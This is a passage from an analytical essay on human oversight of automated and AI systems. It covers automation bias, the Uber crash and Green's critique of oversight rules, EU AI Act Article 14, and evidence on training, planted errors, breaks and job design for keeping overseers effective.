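Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), she later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the main cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was watching a television show on her phone. The board also criticised Uber's safety procedures. According to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), the board said that Uber's development decisions had contributed to the crash and that nobody had dealt with the operators' automation complacency.

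Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could see the road if she looked at it, and she could brake. A wandering mind is easy to excuse given the research on monitoring, but she chose to stream a programme. She therefore bears some responsibility under Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Uber had far more influence over the danger, because it decided how the software would work, which safety features to disable and what to ask of a driver with almost nothing to do. Responsibility isn't a fixed quantity, so blaming Vasquez doesn't mean excusing Uber. The police chief's early remark fits Elish's account better than the board's findings do, since the board found fault with both Vasquez and Uber.

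Elish's cases are famous accidents, mostly seen through American news coverage, so they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story broke, nearly two years after the first overdose. Operators are probably most exposed to blame when they could have done something and the public wants an explanation before anyone has investigated. The benefits officer, whose name is on every approval, would be very exposed.

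### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Elish describes how operators come to be blamed after an accident. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can assign them that blame in advance. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found two flaws, the first being that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Much of the evidence comes from the research on automation bias and on people who reject good advice, but Green adds evidence from American courts. Judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

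The second flaw is that the rules make poor systems acceptable. If an agency promises that a person will check every decision, the public has less reason to ask whether the system is good enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program that predicts reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

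Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the people who used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective.

A match that is right four times in 100 might still be a useful lead if detectives looked for independent evidence before acting on it, so the detective's conduct did matter. But leaders who issue such a tool should expect some officers to trust it too much. When researchers observed London police using live facial recognition, officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

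Green goes further and argues that even perfect oversight would do harm, because it would make unjust uses of algorithms harder to oppose. This is an objection to the systems themselves, such as police facial recognition, and no finding about oversight can settle it. Green's narrower proposal is more persuasive. It would require an agency to justify in writing its choice to use an algorithm for important decisions, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

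### What human review still offers

Not all the evidence supports Green's pessimism. One study Green cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People who deal with families or claimants may know things that aren't in the data, such as that a claimant missed an appointment because they were in hospital. They can also respond to circumstances that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, which is a major reason governments give officials discretion. But officers can't make use of these advantages if they have only 15 seconds for each case.

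Human review may work better as an appeal. Suppose the benefits office has the same officer hear appeals instead of approving decisions in advance. Appeals come from half of the 36 people who wrongly lose their payments and 2% of the other 1,764, or about 53 people a day. At five minutes each, the appeals take less than four and a half hours, so the officer can read every file. About a third of the appeals are justified, so errors are much more common among them than among all decisions, and claimants can supply facts missing from the file. The officer could correct up to 18 errors a day, compared with fewer than two from reading files at random.

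But the other 18 people would get nothing, and those who won would go without money while they waited. Green makes the same objection to relying on a right of appeal, because many people don't know they have it or can't afford to use it. An appeal also does little for someone who has already lost their home. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests combining several kinds of review and keeping individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. The benefits office could then have an officer read the file before stopping a disabled claimant's payments, and leave smaller, more easily reversed decisions to appeal.

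Human review can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve average accuracy, because preventing one disastrous decision may outweigh many small mistakes. But people are especially likely to miss rare errors, so an organisation that relies on this argument needs evidence that its reviewers catch them.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises Article 14, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. They must also be able to intervene in its operation and stay alert to automation bias.

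This law is one of the few that name a psychological effect, automation bias, and the danger is real. But being aware of the bias is a weak defence against it. Instructions to verify everything didn't reliably help Skitka's participants, and Green notes that training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Article 14 also deals mainly with design, while the benefits office sets the quota. The provider could supply a clear display and a working override, but the office could make both useless by allowing 15 seconds for each decision. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time for a decision, so a regulator would have to argue that "support" includes enough time to do the job.

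None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The benefits system would almost certainly be in the first group.

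### What could prove that oversight works

Approval logs and training records show that overseers clicked a button and attended a course, but not that they reviewed decisions properly. Regulators who judge oversight by how often overseers disagree with the system can be badly misled, though Green found guidance that treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful review. If a benefits system is wrong in 2% of cases and an officer rejects 10% of its decisions, at least four in five of those rejections are mistakes.

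A better test would slip invented cases with known errors into the officer's ordinary work. The officer handles 36,000 decisions in 20 working days, so 50 planted errors would raise the error rate only from 2% to about 2.1%. If the officer caught five of the 50, the true detection rate would probably be between 4% and 21%. The office would also need to count how many correct decisions the officer rejected, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

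Planted errors mainly test what the overseer can know. To test causal power, an inspector could reject some decisions and check that the payments continue. Comparing results from the start and end of a shift would give some indication of self-control. The best evidence of intentions may be the office's own records, such as its targets and what happened to officers who missed them. Faas and colleagues note that testing the quality of the overseer's job has also been proposed.

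Baum and Laux warn that borderline results will be hard to judge because there is no agreed standard for "safe enough", but a detection rate of 10% is not borderline. The office could also repeat the test with five minutes per decision instead of 15 seconds. If the same officer then caught 35 of the 50 errors, the quota would be the main reason for the earlier failures, and the manager who set it should answer for them.

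## Which measures keep people able to intervene

With five minutes per decision instead of 15 seconds, the benefits officer would have time to read the file, but could still trust the system too much or slowly forget how to assess a claim without it. Researchers have proposed measures against each of these problems. Solid laboratory tests support some of these measures, while others rest mainly on good sense.

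### Training that includes failures

Warnings and extra practice, the most basic kinds of training, do little by themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and the students in Skitka's study did no better when told they must verify every recommendation. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation on the screen made no difference either.

One form of instruction did help. Skitka told a third of the students about the errors people tend to make with automated aids and how to prevent them. These students followed fewer of the six wrong recommendations than students with ordinary training (an average of 2.59, compared with 3.84), but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

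Letting trainees experience a failure has a larger effect, at least on the kind of failure they experience. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students on the simulated life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when a fault occurred and then diagnosed it. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for about half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test, the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

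| Error | Warned only | Warned, and saw missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The students who had seen missed alarms in training checked the system more often while the alarm was silent. After one missed alarm in the test, the other group did nearly as well. The training mainly let students learn in the classroom, rather than on the job, that an alarm can fail, which matters a great deal if the first missed alarm could kill someone. But it did not protect them from the wrong diagnosis. With only 23 students, the exact percentages are uncertain.

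Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses but never missed a fault. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the system any more often when there was no alarm. So trainees seem to need to see each of the aid's functions fail. For example, a programmer who has seen a coding agent delete the wrong file may watch for deletions but still trust the agent's tests.

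The protection can last for at least a couple of hours. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey break down the results of the life-support experiment in which some students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. Of these students, none of the 22 who then saw about five correct diagnoses accepted the next wrong one, and only two of the 22 who saw about 20 correct ones did. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that people learn from each correct answer that skipping a check does no harm, so they check less, but that a single failure increases checking by much more than a correct answer reduces it. If that is right, the benefit of the training will eventually wear off on a reliable system, but nobody knows whether this takes weeks or years.

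Showing people failures can also make them reject good advice. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, the students who had seen an early failure didn't spend significantly longer on their checks, but they trusted the aid less. In a job where the evidence is less clear, they might have overruled the aid when it was right.

### Making people answer for accuracy

Someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to look for evidence before making it. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

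The result didn't carry over to professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable in a flight simulation had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their flying to an employer, a regulator and their passengers, so being accountable to an experimenter probably adds little.

The pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. An employer can't produce that feeling just by telling staff they will answer for their mistakes.

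Accountability is easy to introduce, but it can do harm if misapplied, as when the benefits office demands reasons only for rejections. The office could instead require reasons for a random sample of decisions, including approvals.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

A person who has been monitoring a machine can regain some attention by doing the task by hand for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* over three 30-minute sessions. They used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automatic routine handling engine faults.

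In the middle of the second session, one group had to handle the engine faults by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly had to do so. The remaining participants kept the automation throughout. All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the automation was running again, both groups that had done manual work detected significantly more failures than before.

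This is one of the few measures that improved monitoring without making the automation less reliable or adding a warning. It took ten minutes out of 90. The improvement lasted for the rest of the experiment, but that was only 40 minutes, so an employer would probably have to repeat the exercise.

Switching between automated and manual control might itself disrupt people's work. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults alternate between ten-minute periods with and without automation, and found no lasting loss when they returned to manual control. Each group had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. It also didn't test people after weeks of automation.

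The choice of who decides when to switch matters more than one might expect. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tried two methods:

- **Brain signals.** A computer estimated how engaged each person was by comparing fast brain waves with slower ones, and switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control accordingly.
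- **A button.** People pressed it whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation.

Each method of switching automation on and off was tested against a comparison group that got the same pattern of switches but had no influence over it. Switching based on brain signals didn't significantly improve performance, though people prone to complacency had better situation awareness with it. People who switched automation with a button had the extra task of deciding when to use it. They managed resources worse than their comparison group and reported a higher workload.

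This is compatible with the case for job control, since choosing every ten seconds whether to use a machine is very different from having a say over one's work. It suggests that employers should schedule short manual periods. In an invoice office, each clerk could process 20 invoices by hand halfway through the shift. Such periods are harder to arrange with a coding agent, because a programmer can't usefully take over half a function for ten minutes. The programmer could instead write every tenth function alone.

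### Practising without the machine

Ten minutes of manual work may restore attention, but maintaining a complex skill takes more practice. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to encourage hand-flying when conditions allow, and its 2022 guidance on flight path management again recommends regular manual practice. This advice follows from general evidence that skills decline without use. A direct test would compare pilots whose airlines follow the advice with similar pilots whose airlines don't.

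In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots had more trouble navigating without a map display than handling the controls, so hand-flying is only part of what they should practise. A pilot who steers by hand while a computer shows where to point the aircraft isn't practising navigation. In a simulator, an instructor can switch off the map as well, and stage emergencies that would be too dangerous to practise in flight.

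*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends similar exercises for people who work with AI, so that an organisation doesn't end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it. The paper doesn't test them, but it is possible to estimate when they would pay off. In the earlier example of an AI system that is nearly always available, the loss of skill caused 85 extra failures in every 10,000 cases. Suppose staff do one case in 20 without AI, and each of those takes an extra half-hour:

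Extra time = 500 cases × 0.5 hours = 250 hours

Time per failure prevented = 250 / 85 ≈ 3 hours

If this practice preserves the whole skill, it is worthwhile when the harm from an average failure outweighs three hours of work. If it preserves only half the skill, the threshold rises to six hours. The practice would probably be worthwhile in medicine either way, but a company that uses AI to sort its internal mail could reasonably let its staff lose the skill.

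The practice has to include difficult cases. If staff choose which cases to handle without the AI, they will tend to pick easy ones, and the skill they need when the AI is wrong will fade.

### Showing what the system is doing and why

Christopher Wickens, one of the researchers behind the lumberjack meta-analysis, has argued for displays that make automation transparent. Operators kept informed by such displays should get the benefits of a high degree of automation but lose less when it fails. In the Boeing 747 case, a prominent display of the autopilot's growing corrections could have alerted the pilots to a problem before the autopilot reached its limit.

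People in the complacency and life-support experiments missed failures that were in plain view. This counts against relying on displays alone, because people may not think about the evidence in front of them.

Another weakness of explanations is that an AI system that makes a mistake also produces the explanation for it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that explanations may themselves be wrong and that users seldom study them closely. In the older experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, explanations made no significant difference.

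The case is stronger for displays that show independent evidence about the process than for those that show the machine's own account of what it is doing. If the Royal Majesty's bridge had displayed the GPS and Loran-C positions on the same chart, the officers would have seen two positions many miles apart. An automated explanation of why the ship was on course would have made matters worse. For a coding agent, the equivalent independent evidence is a test result that doesn't depend on the agent's own understanding of the request.

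Displays also cost attention. Each new indicator competes with the others, and operators already have to work to separate meaningful changes from noise.

### Judging before seeing the answer

An AI system's answer can influence what a person notices in the evidence. If people record their own view before seeing the answer, they can compare the two, and the employer has a record of their unaided judgement.

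In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, including asking them to make their own decision first. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than with ordinary explanations, but they still followed some of it. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so these designs may be least effective for the employees who most need prompting to think.

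Experts can also become too attached to their first answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Some recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't make them slower.

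A person who becomes equally reluctant to accept right and wrong advice hasn't become better at telling them apart. If the AI system is very accurate, the extra reluctance could easily cause more errors than it prevents. The 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also gives no strong reason to prefer either order.

The radiologists probably spent no extra time because they had to read each X-ray anyway. But a programmer who wanted to form a full judgement about a function before seeing the agent's version would have to write the function, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. The programmer could instead spend a minute writing down a few expected results first. In the sports club's bills, for example, a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a zero balance.

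### Planting errors

Airports use planted errors because real weapons are very rare in luggage. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the system reveals that the image was inserted. Screeners therefore see more targets and get immediate feedback, and their employer learns how many they miss.

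Laboratory research supports a slightly different version of this idea. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people willing to report targets when these became rare again. The bursts changed people's criterion for reporting a target, which is what the research on rare targets suggests a remedy should do. They would also be easier to organise than a steady supply of planted errors.

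Bainbridge warned in 1983 against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting it. The warning applies to AI oversight, where a planted error looks like the system's own mistake. Suppose an AI system makes five errors in 1,000 answers and the employer plants 15 more. An overseer who can't tell them apart will think the system makes four times as many errors as it does, and may start to reject good answers. Baggage screening doesn't have this problem, because a fictional gun in a suitcase doesn't make the X-ray machine seem less reliable.

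Telling the overseer immediately after each response which errors were planted should reduce this problem. The employer also has to remove any planted errors that staff miss before they reach a customer, and prevent staff from learning to recognise them. If planted errors are cruder than real ones, people can become very good at finding planted errors but not real ones.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that overseers who miss a planted error could be given a break, a change of task or retraining. It also proposes watching for signs such as shorter review times with no change in the approval rate. Both are forms of workplace surveillance, and the paper warns that companies could use the data to judge performance. Overseers who know that the software is timing each review can also make their reviews appear longer by leaving the window open while they do something else.

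### Dividing the work differently

These measures all try to help someone do a job that the technology has already shaped. *KOMPASS* (Grote, Ryser and colleagues, 2000) instead presents a method for deciding what people and machines should each do in an automated workplace.

In *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002) reject three common ways of dividing work between people and machines, none of which is meant to create a job that a person can do well. Giving each task to whichever is cheaper ignores effects that are hard to measure, such as lost know-how. Automating everything possible leaves people with an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, as Bainbridge described. Comparing people with machines, as the Fitts list does, can leave a person supervising a process that the designer automated because people couldn't control it well enough.

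KOMPASS treats people and machines as complementary, and asks what they could achieve together that neither could achieve alone. It has four phases:

1. Set up the project.
2. Have experts analyse the existing work.
3. Have the design team, including people affected by the change, examine its own assumptions about how to divide the work.
4. Derive requirements for the new jobs and the technology.

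The last phase puts sociotechnical design into practice, because the needs of the job determine what the technology has to do.

Its criteria apply at three levels. Suppose a railway traffic controller has to reroute trains around a blocked line, and the company plans to buy an AI system that proposes one complete plan for the controller to accept or reject. The method might lead to something like this:

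| Level | What KOMPASS asks | With the proposed system | After a redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and machine | Can the controller understand, predict and influence the process? | The controller sees only the finished plan | The controller sets priorities, and the AI works out the effects |
| The person's task | Is it a complete task, with planning, decisions and a chance to learn? | Only approval is left | The controller chooses the strategy and sees how it turned out |
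| The whole work system | Can the people on shift deal with problems where they arise? | A specialist has to change the AI's settings | Controllers can change the priorities themselves |

The redesign requires software that a controller can direct piece by piece. In *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such pieces, using railway traffic control as their example. They break the controller's work into smaller and smaller subtasks, then rate each one as low, medium or high for how clear its purpose is, how well a person can follow how it works, and how sensible its size is. Starting with the smallest subtasks, they move up until they reach one that rates high on all three criteria.

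Finding the trains that will cross a blocked section in a given period is a good task to automate, because the inputs are known and anyone can check the rule. Choosing the best rerouting strategy is a poor task to automate, because it combines several actions and trade-offs. The AI would do tasks of the first kind alone, and the controller would decide how to combine the results.

This would keep the controller involved in planning, which is probably the best protection against the out-of-the-loop problem. It could also lose some of the AI's advantage, because a system that considers the whole network at once may find a better plan than a controller assembling one from parts. In a serious disruption, a controller with too many parts to manage could be overloaded. Dettling and colleagues include this risk in their criteria, but they haven't yet built or tested the system.

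Grote and colleagues likewise base their criteria on theories of control and action rather than a comparison of operators under different designs. Researchers used an extended version of KOMPASS to evaluate a system that supplied parts to a maker of electricity meters, and concluded that more flexible allocation offered the most room for improvement. This conclusion is the method's diagnosis, and doesn't show that acting on it makes people better at catching failures. The strongest evidence for this kind of change is still Wall and colleagues' finding that downtime fell when operators gained wider discretion over their machines.

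KOMPASS also takes time from managers, engineers and the people who do the job, and it has to start before the company signs a contract for the technology. After signing, a railway, for example, may have little left to decide except which button the controller presses.

### Rotation, breaks and workload

Limiting an overseer's other tasks has better experimental support than moving people between jobs, because people in the 1993 complacency experiment monitored well when monitoring was their only task. But people's minds can wander during a single quiet task, as the airline pilots' did, so the best workload is probably low rather than minimal.

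Some evidence also supports breaks. Half an hour of rest restored performance in Mackworth's clock test. European aviation rules normally allow baggage screeners to review images for only 20 minutes at a time. That is roughly when the vigilance decrement appears in the laboratory, though 20 minutes may not be the right limit for every job.

Little evidence supports rotation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task, and sharing long-running work between several people. These ideas are sensible, and alternating with unaided work would give people practice as well as relief. But the paper does not test whether rotated overseers catch more of an agent's mistakes.

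Rotation can also leave an overseer without the understanding of the process that they need. Suppose a new operator takes 20 minutes to get a feel for a chemical process, which is within the range Bainbridge gave. The person in charge then lacks a full understanding for a third of the time if operators change every hour, but only a twelfth if they change every four hours. Frequent rotation therefore suits work made up of separate items, such as bags or invoices, much better than a continuous process or an agent's long programming task.

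### Comparing the measures

Most of these measures each address only one of the mechanisms that make people less able to intervene, so an employer may need several. Planted errors and scheduled breaks have a practical advantage because they don't depend on people noticing that they are tired.

| Measure | Mechanism | Strength of evidence | Main cost | Tests with AI systems, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
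| Explaining common errors | Automation bias | One experiment; fewer wrong recommendations followed, no fewer missed events | Little | No direct test |
| Experience of failures | Complacency and automation bias | Good in small experiments, but only for the function that failed | Staging each kind of failure; possible distrust | Dissanayake and colleagues: silent defects fixed more often straight after a visible failure, from very few cases |
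| Accountability for accuracy | Automation bias | Helped students, not pilots | Unfair blame if people lack time or information | *Don't blame me*: people without a real choice felt less connected to the outcome |
| Short periods of manual work | Complacency | Good in the laboratory, for under an hour | Lost output; extra workload if people choose each switch | No direct test |
| Regular unaided practice | Skill decay | Good on disuse in general, weak on particular schedules | Staff time and simulators | Pedersen and colleagues: no clear loss of skill after AI use, so the need varies |
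| Displays and explanations | Out-of-the-loop problem | Mixed; best case is for independent evidence | Attention; explanations can persuade people of errors | Vaccaro and colleagues: larger gains with explanations, but only a correlation |
| Judging first | Automation bias | Moderate for reducing reliance, mixed for accuracy | Users dislike it; good advice rejected | Everett and colleagues: AI helped whether consulted first or second |
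| Planted errors | Low prevalence effect | Moderate for bursts of practice with feedback | Distrust, surveillance, errors that escape | Anthropic: testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which measured the problem without treating it |
| KOMPASS | Out-of-the-loop problem and poor job design | Mainly theory | Design time before purchase | Dettling and colleagues: a method, not yet tested |
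| Fewer competing tasks | Complacency | Good in short experiments | More staff; boredom | Faas and colleagues: participants couldn't regrade every answer in the time allowed |
| Breaks | Vigilance decrement | Good for simple watching tasks | Cover for the person resting | No direct test |
| Rotation | Fatigue and skill decay | Thin | Repeated handovers | Recommended in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* without a test |
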